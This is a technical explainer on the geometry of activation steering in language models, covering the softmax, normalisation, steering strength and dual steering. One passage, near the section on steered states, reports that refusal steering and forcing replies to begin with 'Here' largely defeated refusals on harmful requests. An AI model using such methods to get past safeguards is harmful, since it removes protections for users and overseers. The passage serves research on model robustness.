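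The target token i has the largest slope when w_i·v > w_j·v for every other token j. In a readout without biases, this is also the condition for v itself, taken as a final state, to lie in the target's cell, which is a cone. Adding any direction inside that cone with enough strength makes the target the top token from any starting state. Directions near the middle of the cone usually need less strength than those near its edge, where another token has nearly the same slope.

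A token with a bounded cell can't satisfy the condition for any v, because a token with the largest slope would rank first at every sufficiently large strength, and a straight line always leaves a bounded region. Along (1, 1), for example, a line enters D's triangle only if the start's two coordinates differ by less than 2.5. No single strength puts D first from all the starts that qualify. D ranks first at strengths between 1.583 and 3.667 from (−2, −2), but between 4.583 and 6.667 from (−5, −5).

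*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. The experiment took the vector that steers a model from one software tool to another and split it into two parts, one along w_i, the output direction of the target tool's first token, and one perpendicular to it. At the last layer, the perpendicular part alone was much less effective than the full vector. If we ignore the final normalisation, the perpendicular part gives the target a slope of zero, so the target's probability can rise only while the average slope is negative.

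Steering the final state has two limitations. The slopes come from only a few thousand coordinates, and they are the same in every context. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied the second limitation without the first in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. They add a freely chosen number to each token's logit and keep it the same at every step. Steering the final state is the special case where the number for token i is α s_i.

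They compare this with the ideal correction, which maximises a reward, such as correct answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal correction usually depends on the text so far. A fixed shift is as good as the ideal correction if the ideal correction adds the same numbers to the logits in every context, up to a constant shared by all tokens. For steering to be as good, those numbers must also have the form w_i·v.

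When the ideal varies with context, Cohen and colleagues prove that a fixed shift improves the average reward by at least

(V₀/R)(1 − exp(−R/τ)) − Rε√(T/8)

where rewards range from 0 to R, V₀ is the average variance of the reward within a prompt, τ sets the weight of the penalty, ε is the largest mismatch between the fixed and ideal corrections in any context, and T is the number of tokens. For rewards between 0 and 1, the first term is at most 0.25. At 2,048 tokens, the maximum length they use for scaling their length penalty, the second term is 16ε. The guarantee is therefore empty unless ε is below about 0.016, summed over the whole vocabulary, which seems far too strict for real text. Their learned shifts still improved results on mathematical and reasoning tests, so the bound is very pessimistic.

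*SLOT* chooses a new vector for each prompt, so no single vector has to suit every prompt. It optimises the vector for about three steps to make the prompt's own text more probable, then uses it for the whole answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 57.5% to 66.2%. The slopes help explain the gain, because the vectors raised the logits of tokens such as "think" and "reasoning" and lowered that of the end-of-text token the most, which tends to make answers longer. On C-Eval, a Chinese examination set, the older Qwen-7B gained only one point on average and did worse in the humanities.

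### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) built a theory of steering strength from the reweighting formula. Their theoretical model gives each distinct context its own freely trainable vector and feeds it directly into a readout without biases or normalisation. It has no attention or feed-forward layers.

Each context in the training data contains tokens from only one concept's set, such as "aab" for lower-case letters. Token z follows a context of its own concept with probability a_z and any other context with a smaller probability b_z. The analysis assumes that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. This was nearly true of a small trained example, which had a loss of 1.3318 against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317.

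Their steering vector is the difference of means between positive and negative contexts. Up to a constant shared by all tokens, the slope of token z is then

M(z) = (average of log p(z) over positive contexts) − (average of log p(z) over negative contexts)

This relation holds for any softmax readout, even without their assumptions about the data, if p is the model's own probability and v is a difference of means taken at the final state. A token's slope is therefore the average gain in its log-probability from negative to positive texts.

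Because M(z) compares logarithms, it can be large for tokens that are rare even in the positive texts. A word whose probability rises from 5% in the negative texts to 50% in the positive texts has a slope of 2.3, while one that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a slope of 6.9. If both words start at their negative-text probabilities, the rare word becomes more likely than the common one at a strength of about 3.9. This may be one reason very strong steering produces strange words.

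Their first theorem shows that each token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except for tokens with the largest or smallest slope. This follows from the softmax alone. Their claim that target tokens peak later than all others also requires every target token to have a higher slope than every other token. Their assumptions about the data ensure this by making M(z) positive for target tokens and zero or negative for the rest, but this need not hold in real text. Exclamation marks, for example, are probably more common in joyful text than in gloomy text, although few people would list them as tokens for joy.

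The second theorem expresses the probability of a whole concept as a tanh curve (a rescaled sigmoid) of a function ν(α) plus a constant. Any quantity between 0 and 1 can be written as a sigmoid of its own log-odds, so the formula alone does little to constrain the curve's shape. The softmax does ensure that ν grows at most in proportion to α. The guarantee that the target concept's probability always rises depends, again, on the separation of slopes, and a clean S-shape requires the gap between the two average slopes to be roughly constant.

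If a concept contains no token with the largest or smallest slope, its probability approaches zero at large strengths. This follows from the reweighting formula and from Taimeskhanov and colleagues' own formula and proof, although they write that the probability returns to its unsteered value. They note that an earlier theorem by Park, Choe and Veitch predicts no change for unrelated concepts, and they suspect that the disagreement comes from different assumptions and definitions. The reweighting formula supports a narrower form of that prediction, in which two tokens with equal slopes keep the same relative odds while both lose probability.

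### The cost in cross-entropy

The third theorem is about cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next, so that higher values mean worse predictions. For small strengths, the increase is

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ α² × (average over contexts of the variance of the slopes)

If that variance is 1, for example, a strength of 0.5 adds about 0.125 and raises perplexity by 13%.

The change is quadratic only if it has no term proportional to α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive this by assuming perfect training, but a much weaker condition is enough. The derivative at α = 0 is the average slope of the model's predictions minus the average slope of the tokens that actually come next, so the term is zero whenever these two averages are equal over the text as a whole.

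GPT-2 should come close to meeting this condition for every v. Steering its final state by αv has the same effect as replacing c, the learned vector that its final normalisation adds, with c + αv. If training has found the best c, no small change to c can reduce the average loss on text like the training data. The same argument applies to models with a learned output bias. Llama models have neither this added vector nor an output bias, so a small amount of steering in some direction could slightly reduce their average loss.

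Softmax alone makes the cross-entropy a convex function of α, so if there is no linear term, steering cannot reduce the average loss at any strength. Without a final normalisation, the loss eventually grows in proportion to α. These results apply to average text, not to every task. A vector can raise the average loss and still improve mathematics scores, as the vector of Sinii and colleagues may well do, and the method in *SLOT* explicitly lowers the loss on one prompt at a time.

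### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on a small one-layer model they trained and on ten public models of up to 8 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used 12 concepts, including joy, depression, evil, lying, medicine and coding. They mostly steered a middle layer, where the later layers and the final normalisation can bend the straight lines, so the experiments test more than the softmax formula.

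For each model and concept, they tracked the eight tokens that were most probable at a strength of 200. As strength grew, most of these tokens rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. Some rise was almost certain, because the tokens were chosen for being probable at high strength. The later fall is more informative, and so are the tokens' meanings. Steering towards joy favoured words such as "happiness" and "laughter", and steering towards medicine favoured "cardiovascular" and "patients". When the vector was added at early layers, the favoured tokens were less related to the concept. Tokens with the largest M(z) generally dominated when the vector was added at the last layer, as the theory requires, but not when it was added at intermediate layers.

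In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero steering strength and rose on either side of that minimum. It levelled off at large strengths because of the final normalisation. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell as steering towards evil grew stronger.

The concept curves agreed less well with the theory. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that the predicted S-shape appeared more often than not. It was cleaner for joy than for lying, and less consistent in Llama 2 and at early layers. The judging model counted the concept as present if the output contained one related word, even in a meaningless sentence, so the text may be unusable even when the curve rises.

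In some of the failures, a hyphen or a full stop became the most probable token over a range of strengths, and the output degenerated into punctuation. The upper envelope suggests how this could happen. Punctuation is common in nearly every context, so its logit starts high, and even a modest positive slope can lift it above that of the original top token before the logits of the rarer concept words, which rise faster, catch up. Stronger steering would then restore the concept but do more damage to the rest of the output. No one seems to have tested this explanation by measuring the slopes in the failed cases.

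Another failure came partly from the judge. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil made the measured level of the concept rise, dip and rise again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had misclassified as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of sad but harmless text, removed most of the early spike. The words still fit the pattern of tokens with intermediate slopes, which gain probability at moderate strengths and then lose it to tokens with steeper slopes.

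## What changes when normalisation and further layers come after the added vector?

A token's logit changes linearly with the steering strength only if the vector is added directly to the final state. Most people add the vector earlier, so several more layers usually process the result before the final normalisation rescales it.

### The ellipsoid of final states

Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides the last hidden state h by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, write it as a formula equivalent to

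x = g ⊙ h / √(‖h‖²/d + ε)

Here g is the vector of gains, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, d is the number of dimensions, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates at the start and adds the learned vector c at the end.

If we ignore ε, the division gives every state the length √d, so all states lie on a sphere. The gains stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid, and c moves its centre away from the origin, as *Traveling Words* (2023) describes. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes one dimension. Its ellipsoid therefore lies inside a hyperplane, according to *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026). In practice, ε leaves the states slightly inside the surface.

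This constraint is precise enough to identify a model from its output. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) collected log-probabilities from Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B, Olmo 2 7B and gpt-oss. After undoing each model's readout and gains, they measured how far the result lay from the sphere. The model that produced an output always fitted it best, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 from its own second-to-last training checkpoint.

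*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes the logits a model can produce as the solutions of many linear equations and one quadratic equation. The linear equations correspond to the fixed combinations of log-probabilities, and the quadratic one comes from the normalisation. A vector added before the normalisation can't break any of these equations. *SLOT* adds its vector after the normalisation, so it can push the final state off the ellipsoid and break the quadratic equation, but the linear equations still hold.

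### A cap on probability ratios

Let u be the normalised state before the gains, with length √d. The gains can move from the state to the unembedding vectors, and c can move into the biases:

ℓ_i = w̃_i·u + b̃_i, with w̃_i = g ⊙ w_i and b̃_i = b_i + w_i·c

(For LayerNorm, we also subtract from w̃_i the mean of its coordinates.) The log-odds of tokens i and j are then (w̃_i − w̃_j)·u + b̃_i − b̃_j. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

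p_i / p_j ≤ exp(√d ‖w̃_i − w̃_j‖ + b̃_i − b̃_j)

The two sides are equal when u points along w̃_i − w̃_j. As long as the readout and the final normalisation stay the same, no prompt, steering vector or retraining of earlier layers can exceed this ratio. The table gives the cap for a model with 4,096 dimensions and no biases.

| Distance between w̃_i and w̃_j | Largest possible p_i / p_j |
|---|---|
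| 0.0001 | 1.006 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 80 trillion |

For most pairs of tokens, the cap on either token's probability is probably too high to matter, but it does matter for near-duplicates, such as the tight cluster of tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B. If two tokens' readout vectors are 0.01 apart, neither token can have more than 66% of the probability, however strong the steering.

The cap also sets a minimum probability for every token. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that if no final state is longer than R and no unembedding vector is longer than G, each token in a vocabulary of size V has a probability of at least exp(−2RG)/V. So steering can make a token extremely unlikely but can't reduce its probability to zero.

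In the toy readout, "father" is at (1, 0), "mother" at (−1, 0) and "friend" at (0, 1). Without normalisation, strong steering can bring the probability of "mother" as close to 100% as we like. If normalisation fixes the length of the final state at √2, "mother" can be at most 17 times as likely as "father", and its probability can't exceed 81%.

Training sets the height of the cap through the gains and the unembedding vectors. It can't raise confidence by lengthening the last hidden state, because the final normalisation cancels any change of length. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that without this normalisation, a longer state lowers the training loss whenever the correct token is already ahead. They tested this on small models, with 1 to 30 million parameters, by gradually removing the final normalisation while training on simple stories. The logits grew rapidly unless an extra penalty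 held the states near a fixed length.

### The same winners at the same strengths

Suppose we add v to the last hidden state, just before the final normalisation, in a model where every b̃_i is zero. Ignoring ε, the logits become

ℓ_i(α) = (√d / ‖h + αv‖) · (w̃_i·h + α w̃_i·v)

The second bracket is still a straight line in α, as it was without normalisation, but its slope now includes the gains. The factor in front is positive and the same for every token, so it can't change which logit is highest. The tokens on the upper envelope of these lines therefore still have the highest logit in the same order and at the same strengths.

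The probabilities behave differently. If θ is the angle between h + αv and w̃_i − w̃_j, then

log(p_i / p_j) = √d ‖w̃_i − w̃_j‖ cos θ

As α grows, the state turns from the direction of h towards the direction of v, so the log-odds level off instead of continuing to rise. They can also peak before levelling off. In the toy readout with states normalised to length √2, steering from (2, −1) along (−1, 0) raises the probability of "mother" to 81% at a strength of about 4. The probability then declines towards 77%, even though "mother" has the largest slope of the three. Without normalisation, it would keep rising.

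### Cells with curved walls

Biases change this account because normalisation rescales w̃_i·h but leaves b̃_i alone. Token i beats token j when

√d (w̃_i − w̃_j)·h > (b̃_j − b̃_i) ‖h‖

Doubling h doubles both sides, so in the space of hidden states before normalisation, every cell is a cone with its tip at the origin, even in a model with biases. But the wall between i and j is no longer flat. It consists of the directions that make one particular angle with w̃_i − w̃_j, and the cosine of that angle is

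(b̃_j − b̃_i) / (√d ‖w̃_i − w̃_j‖)

In three dimensions, this wall is shaped like an ice-cream cone. The token with the lower bias wins inside the cone, which is convex, and the token with the higher bias wins in the non-convex region outside it. A token that gets much of its score from its bias can therefore have a cell that is dented or even split into separate pieces. If the fraction is 1 or more, the cone disappears and token i can never beat token j.

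In the readout with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, −1) and D = (0.2, 0.2) with a bias of 1, D ranks first when the final state lies inside a certain triangle. If normalisation fixes the length at √2, the possible final states form a circle that passes through the triangle only near its three corners. In the space of states before normalisation, D's cell is therefore three separate wedges, one 56 degrees wide and two 25 degrees wide. At length 3, as in the earlier example, the circle misses the triangle and D can't rank first.

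A token that has lost first place can now regain it as the steering strength α increases. From the hidden state (1, −1.5), along v = (0, 1), D ranks first up to a strength of 0.5, then A up to 1.8, then D again up to 4.8, and then B. Any two tokens can swap places at most twice along a line, because setting the two sides of the inequality equal and squaring them gives a quadratic equation in α. When the biases are zero, they can swap at most once.

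GPT-2's final normalisation adds c, which curves the walls of its cells. An output bias also curves the walls. Llama models have neither, so their walls stay flat. The strength of the curvature depends on the size of the differences in b̃ relative to √d ‖w̃_i − w̃_j‖.

### Very strong steering

With normalisation, very strong steering leads to a definite limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the logits of a steered transformer approach those that the readout would give to v alone:

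logits → W · LN(v)

Here W is the matrix of unembedding vectors and LN is the final normalisation. For large negative strengths, −v replaces v. The result holds for a vector added at any layer. The later layers normalise their inputs, so the total R(α) that they add because of the steering stays bounded as αv grows. Eventually αv becomes much larger than the original hidden state and the later layers' contributions combined, and the final normalisation then removes its length.

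The limiting output probabilities do not depend on the prompt. In the toy readout with states normalised to length √2, steering along (−1, 0) from either (2, 1) or (2, 5) gives limiting probabilities of 77% for "mother", 19% for "friend" and 5% for "father".

This makes it easy to force a token. Any hidden state that ranks the token first after normalisation can be used as v, and with enough strength it puts the token first after every prompt. This works for almost every token that has a cell, except those whose cells miss the ellipsoid. It works for D in the four-token readout at length √2, although no vector could put D first from every starting state without normalisation. Steering along (1, 1) ends at the final state (1, 1), inside D's triangle, where D has a probability of 42%.

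The drawback is that the model's output barely depends on the preceding text. If the vector is added at every position, including those of newly generated tokens, the model draws each token from nearly the same distribution. If it always picks the most likely token, it repeats one token indefinitely.

The limit may also fail to express the concept in the intended way. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards lying at a strength of 200, the most probable tokens included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". Steering towards sycophancy favoured "superior" and "brilliant". These words suit text about lies or flattery, but repeating them is not lying or flattery. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend considering only strengths below the point where the output stops depending on the prompt, and choosing the one that shows the concept most without exceeding a set loss of quality.

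### Angle and length

Normalisation removes the length of a hidden state, so Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether steering should change only its direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* covers seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered three quarters of the way through each network, using difference-of-means vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, with two datasets for sentiment.

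They first checked whether the concept information lies in the direction or the length of the hidden states. Linear probes trained on hidden states rescaled to length 1 were about as accurate as probes trained on the original states, while probes that received only the length did little better than chance. We would expect this in models whose layers normalise their inputs, because a concept that only changes the length would have almost no effect on those layers.

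For steering, they measured the cosine γ between the hidden state and the steering vector, and they compared two ways to reach the same γ. One adds as much of the vector as each state needs and lets the state get longer. The other rotates the state and keeps its original length r:

y = r (γs + √(1 − γ²) q)

Here s is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and q is the direction of the part of the original state perpendicular to s. Both methods produce the same direction. But at high γ, rotation raised perplexity on Wikipedia text much more than the other method did and lowered scores further on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

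They then rotated the states to γ = 0.7 and multiplied their length by β. Raising β from 1 to 1.2 divided perplexity by about 1.8, while the measures of the concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The highest of the four values they tried was 1.2, and it always gave the lowest perplexity at this γ, so the best value may be higher.

Length can matter at a middle layer because it affects how much later layers can change the state's direction. Those layers read a normalised input, so doubling the state's length barely changes what the next layer adds, but halves the size of that addition relative to the state. Rotation also shrinks the part of the state that was there before steering. If a state starts perpendicular to s, rotating it to γ = 0.7 leaves that part at 71% of its former length. Reaching the same γ by adding the vector leaves that part intact and makes the whole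 state 40% longer. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer state has more capacity to represent other information. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Another of their results complicates both. When they added the same amount of the vector to every state, restoring the original length afterwards made very little difference, even though that step also changes only the length. Adding a fixed amount turns long states less than short ones, while the methods with a set γ turn every state to the same angle. Length may therefore matter mainly when steering makes a large turn in states that a fixed addition would turn only slightly.

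### When more layers follow

When a vector is added at a middle layer, the final state usually follows a curve, because R(α) changes direction as well as size. One artificial neuron is enough to disrupt the order of the tokens. Suppose we steer the three-token toy readout, without normalisation, from (2, 1) along (−1, 0). When the first coordinate falls below −3, a later neuron adds 3 to it for each unit of the shortfall, up to a maximum of 9.

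| Strength α | Top token |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | father |
| 1 to 3 | friend |
| 3 to 6 | mother |
| 6 to 7 | friend |
| 7 to 10 | father |
| 10 to 12 | friend |
| above 12 | mother |

Without the neuron, "mother" would stay first at every strength above 3. Because of the neuron, someone who tried only strengths 2 and 8 could conclude that the vector never produces "mother". The neuron's contribution has a maximum, like the contributions of real layers that normalise their inputs, so "mother" ranks first again at all high enough strengths.

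Small strengths are easier to analyse. A small change at the middle layer reaches the last hidden state multiplied by J, the Jacobian, which is the table of derivatives of the last hidden state with respect to the earlier one. Apart from the final rescaling, token i's logit then changes at a rate of

w̃_i·(Jv) = (Jᵀw̃_i)·v

The vector Jᵀw̃_i therefore plays the same role at the middle layer as w̃_i does at the readout. Because J depends on the prompt, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) averages it over many texts.

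Their experiments on transferring steering vectors between models show how much the later layers matter. They steered towards one word and recorded the side effects on about 2,500 others. When added a fifth to a third of the way through the network, transferred vectors built with J had side effects whose rank correlation with those of the receiving model's own vector was 0.85 to 0.86, compared with 0.44 to 0.48 for transferred vectors built from raw unembedding vectors. So at an early layer, adding a word's unembedding vector has quite different effects from adding the direction that the later layers turn into that word.

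The bending can be useful because a curve can pass through cells that a straight line would miss. The later layers can also turn the same vector into different changes in different contexts, as in the persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues. But every path ends at a final state on the ellipsoid, where the fixed combinations of log-probabilities and the cap on ratios still hold. Steering therefore cannot reach a token with no cell, or make "mother" and "uncle" the top two candidates when the gender differences are exactly equal.

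### Vectors trained for one layer at a time

Sinii and colleagues repeated their reinforcement-learning experiment at every other layer, training one vector at a time, to measure what the later layers add. They tested the vectors on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average scores when the models sample their answers.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
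| None | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector after the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector after the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Best vector at a single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full retraining | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In both models, letting one more layer process the vector improved the score by 5 to 8 points. In Qwen, the vector from the second-to-last layer favours the opening word "To", as the last-layer vector does. But in other contexts it favours "calculations" over "solution", or a new line or a code comment over continuing the sentence.

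Sinii and colleagues added the second-to-last vector at different points in the last layer to find out which part of the layer was responsible for the vector's gain. Adding it after the whole layer reduced the gain to about that of the last-layer vector. Adding it after attention but before the feed-forward network kept more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. A new vector trained at this point did as well as the second-to-last one in both models. Most of the improvement therefore needs only the feed-forward network, which can respond differently to the same vector depending on context.

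They also followed the changes that each Qwen vector caused through the network. The changes remained partly aligned across tokens but soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. By the end of the network, vectors added at different earlier layers had produced similar average changes, with cosines of at least 0.75. The cosine between these changes and the change from the last-layer vector was only about 0.21, so adding an early vector is not equivalent to adding the last-layer vector.

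An intermediate normalisation can also weaken a vector. In Qwen, the vectors for layers 23 and 24 scored about 21, while those for layers 22 and 25 scored 35.5 and 38.2. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at several points between layers 24 and 25, and the score recovered once they added the vector after layer 25's input normalisation. The normalisation was therefore the obstacle, although they don't explain why it was worse there than at other layers. A similar failure elsewhere could be mistaken for a limit of the readout.

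### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, steering produces a hidden state that no prompt can reproduce exactly.

The proof starts from the fact that prompts are countable, so their hidden states at a given layer and position leave almost all of the space empty. The squared distance between the hidden states of a steered prompt and any other prompt is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. So if a model starts from random weights and trains for a finite number of steps, the steered state will almost surely not exactly match the state from any other prompt. This result covers difference-of-means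 vectors. If someone chooses a vector to force a match at one position, the states almost surely differ again at the next.

The experiments testing this used three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and vectors for refusal and for an evil persona. An existing algorithm recovers a prompt from its hidden states by trying every token at each position in turn. It recovered the prompt from ordinary states but failed at the first token on steered ones. The ordinary states nearest to the steered ones usually came from the original prompt.

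A prompt can still produce the same output as steering. A model writes a given token for every final state in that token's cell, and a cell that contains a steered state can also contain the states of many prompts. The theorem rules out only exact matches between a prompt's state and a steered state. It would apply even if the added vector were random and a billionth as long as the hidden state, though adding such a vector would almost never change the text. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt's state can come to a steered one. Their proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers store numbers with limited precision, but the search also failed on a model with 4-bit weights.

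Their own experiments include prompts that change the model's behaviour without reproducing the hidden states that steering produces. When they put 32 to 64 examples of harmful answers in the prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused less often, but its hidden states moved further from the steered ones. A simpler change, forcing the reply to begin with "Here", raised the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase from 3.8% to 92.8% on 572 harmful requests in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, close to the 99% that steering achieved.

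In a version of that model trained to resist internal attacks, the "Here" trick never worked, while steering still succeeded 91% of the time. This fits their warning that successful steering doesn't prove a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. But the failure of one trick doesn't prove every prompt would fail, and the theorem can't settle this because it compares hidden states, not the text they lead to.

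## Can steering that follows the output geometry avoid side effects?

Steering can produce the intended word and still disturb the rest of the output. In the toy readout with "father" at (1, 0), "mother" at (−1, 0) and "friend" at (0, 1), steering from (2, 1) along (−1, 0) raises the probability of "friend" from 27% to 58% before returning it to 27%. Several methods published in 2026 try to avoid such side effects by choosing a steering path based on how it changes the output.

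### Why a straight path leaks probability

"Friend" becomes more probable, although its logit stays the same, because the exponentials of the other two words' logits add up to less. Between (2, 1) and (0, 1), the exponential for "father" falls from 7.4 to 1, while the one for "mother" rises only from 0.1 to 1.

The same thing happens on any straight line between two final states. At the midpoint, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends, which is small if either probability is small. Words that are likely at only one end therefore become less likely than words that are fairly likely at both. Park and colleagues show this for a context that predicts "Paris" and another that predicts "Berlin". Halfway between them, the model favours words such as "the" and "called".

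A better probe would not prevent the leak. The log-odds of "mother" over "father" are exactly −2x₁, so a probe with weights (−2, 0) is perfect here, but adding those weights to the final state still causes the leak. This raises the probe's score by moving the state the shortest distance, but distance between final states is a poor measure of how much the probabilities change.

### Steering the average unembedding vector

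Park and colleagues, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describe each final state by a second set of coordinates. These are the coordinates of the average unembedding vector under the current output distribution:

φ(x) = Σ p_i w_i

In the toy readout, φ is (p(father) − p(mother), p(friend)), so moving φ horizontally shifts probability between "father" and "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". The paper's method, dual steering, adds the probe's weights β to φ instead of to x. The goal is a final state whose average unembedding vector is φ(x₀) + tβ, where x₀ is the original state and t sets the strength.

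There is usually no simple formula for the x that gives a chosen φ, so the method takes small steps. If x changes by a small vector Δ, each probability p_i changes by p_i(w_i − φ)·Δ. The average then changes by

Σ p_i (w_i − φ) ((w_i − φ)·Δ) = Cov·Δ

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its probability. To move φ by a small amount εβ, we solve

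Cov·Δ = εβ

for Δ, take the step, and recompute Cov at the new state. At (2, 1) the solution points along (−1, −0.96), so the state moves down almost as fast as it moves left. The path dips to (0, −0.33) and then climbs back to (−2, 1), where the straight path also arrives.

| "Mother" as a share of "father" plus "mother" | "Friend", straight path | "Friend", dual steering | State under dual steering |
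|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 27% | (2, 1) |
| 12% | 47% | 27% | (1, 0.11) |
| 50% | 58% | 27% | (0, −0.33) |
| 88% | 47% | 27% | (−1, 0.11) |
| 98% | 27% | 27% | (−2, 1) |

### What the theorem guarantees

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering is the best way to reach a given probe score, if "best" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(P₀‖P) = Σ p₀(i) log(p₀(i) / p(i))

where P₀ is the original distribution and P the steered one. The proof is short. As a function of x, this divergence equals log Z(x) − φ(x₀)·x plus a constant, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Its gradient is φ(x) − φ(x₀). At the lowest point on the plane where β·x has the required value, the gradient must be perpendicular to the plane, and so parallel to β. Hence φ(x) = φ(x₀) + tβ for some t.

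Because plain addition reweights probabilities exponentially, it also minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence for a given average slope, but with P₀ and P swapped. At the halfway point, D(P‖P₀) is 0.78 for plain addition and 0.97 for dual steering, while D(P₀‖P) is 0.64 for plain addition and 0.44 for dual steering. D(P‖P₀) heavily penalises giving probability to words that started with little, so it favours "friend", which began at 27%, over "mother", which began at 1%. D(P₀‖P) penalises taking probability away from words that started with it, which protects "friend" when the state moves on. Neither order is correct in general, but D(P₀‖P) is closer to what most people mean by leaving the rest of the output alone.

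The theorem so far is about total change, which includes the intended change. To reach a conclusion about off-target change, Park and colleagues need two assumptions. The probe must be accurate, meaning that its score alone determines the probability of the concept at every final state. The concept must also factorise from the rest of the output, so that every pair, such as "father" and "mother" or "uncle" and "aunt", has the same odds of its female word. The divergence then splits into

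D(P₀‖P) = m₀ · D(concept) + D(off-target)

where m₀ is the original probability of all the paired words together. The off-target distribution merges each pair into a single item and keeps all other words separate. A fixed probe score fixes the concept term, so minimising the total also minimises the off-target term.

These assumptions hold together only if every pair has the same difference vector and the probe's weights equal that vector. The toy readout, with one pair and probe weights of (−2, 0), meets both conditions. If the probe had learned a false association between female contexts and friendship, and had weights of (−1, 0.5), dual steering would raise the probability of "friend" to 62% by the time "father" and "mother" were equally likely. Plain addition with the same weights would raise it to 79%.

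Park and colleagues checked the probe assumption on real models and found that it fails. At a given probe score, steered states usually had lower odds of the concept than states from real contexts. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to their experiments, whose results have to be judged separately.

### At the edge of the convex hull

φ is an average of the unembedding vectors, so it must stay inside their convex hull and can move only so far in any direction. In the toy readout with "friend" at 27%, φ can move left toward the point where "mother" has the remaining 73% and "father" has nothing, but no final state reaches that point. Plain addition can raise "mother" above 73% because it eventually takes probability from "friend" as well.

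Steering can also run into trouble at the start if the model is confident, because φ then lies close to a corner or an edge of the hull. The covariance matrix is nearly singular there, so moving the state in some directions hardly changes φ. If only "father" and "uncle" have noticeable probability, Cov reflects the difference between those two words and almost nothing about "mother", so the equation Cov·Δ = εβ has no usable solution.

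In the toy readout, the step can be far too large. At (5, 0), "father" has a probability of 99.3%. To shift φ by only 0.01 towards "mother", the equation gives a step of about 55 units to the left, although 10 units would complete the swap.

Park and colleagues' solution is to add a small constant ρ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which makes the equation solvable everywhere. Their algorithm repeats three operations:

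1. Compute the token probabilities at the current state, and from them Cov.
2. Solve (Cov + ρI)v = β, with ρ = 0.005 and I the identity matrix.
3. Move the state by a fixed distance in the direction of v.

This is nearly the exact dual step in directions where the variance is much larger than ρ, and nearly plain addition where the variance is much smaller. So when the model is very confident, the method starts out close to the plain addition it is meant to replace, until the target words have enough probability to contribute noticeably to Cov. The measurements fit this description. The change in φ is poorly aligned with β at first, becomes better aligned as steering proceeds, and becomes less aligned again as φ approaches the far side of the hull.

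Gemma-3-4B, the model they steered, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so they compute Cov from only the 20,000 most probable tokens and solve the equation approximately. Each small step still needs its own solution, whereas plain addition uses one vector for the whole text.

### Tests on words and images

Park and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B on changes of verb form, such as from "maintain" to "maintains", and on the change from English to French. They took contexts from web text and kept those where the three most probable tokens all belonged to one side of the concept and together had at least 70% of the probability. They also tested MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with pictures, by treating a collection of images as the vocabulary and using concepts such as dog versus cat and red versus blue.

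They used three measures of off-target change:

- the total probability of the paired words, which should stay constant;
- the divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering;
- the change in the ranking of the off-target items, with more weight on items that began with high probability.

Both methods raised the concept's probability to nearly one, but dual steering generally did better on all three measures at intermediate strengths. In a context ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", plain addition at these strengths moved a lot of probability to "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". For the caption "a photo of one cat", plain addition towards "dog" made a picture of a cat with a dog rank first at some intermediate strengths. That picture has no partner in the concept, so its probability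 should have stayed the same.

The ungrammatical phrase "To build and maintains" in the first example also shows that the experiment measures only control over one word choice, not the quality of the sentence.

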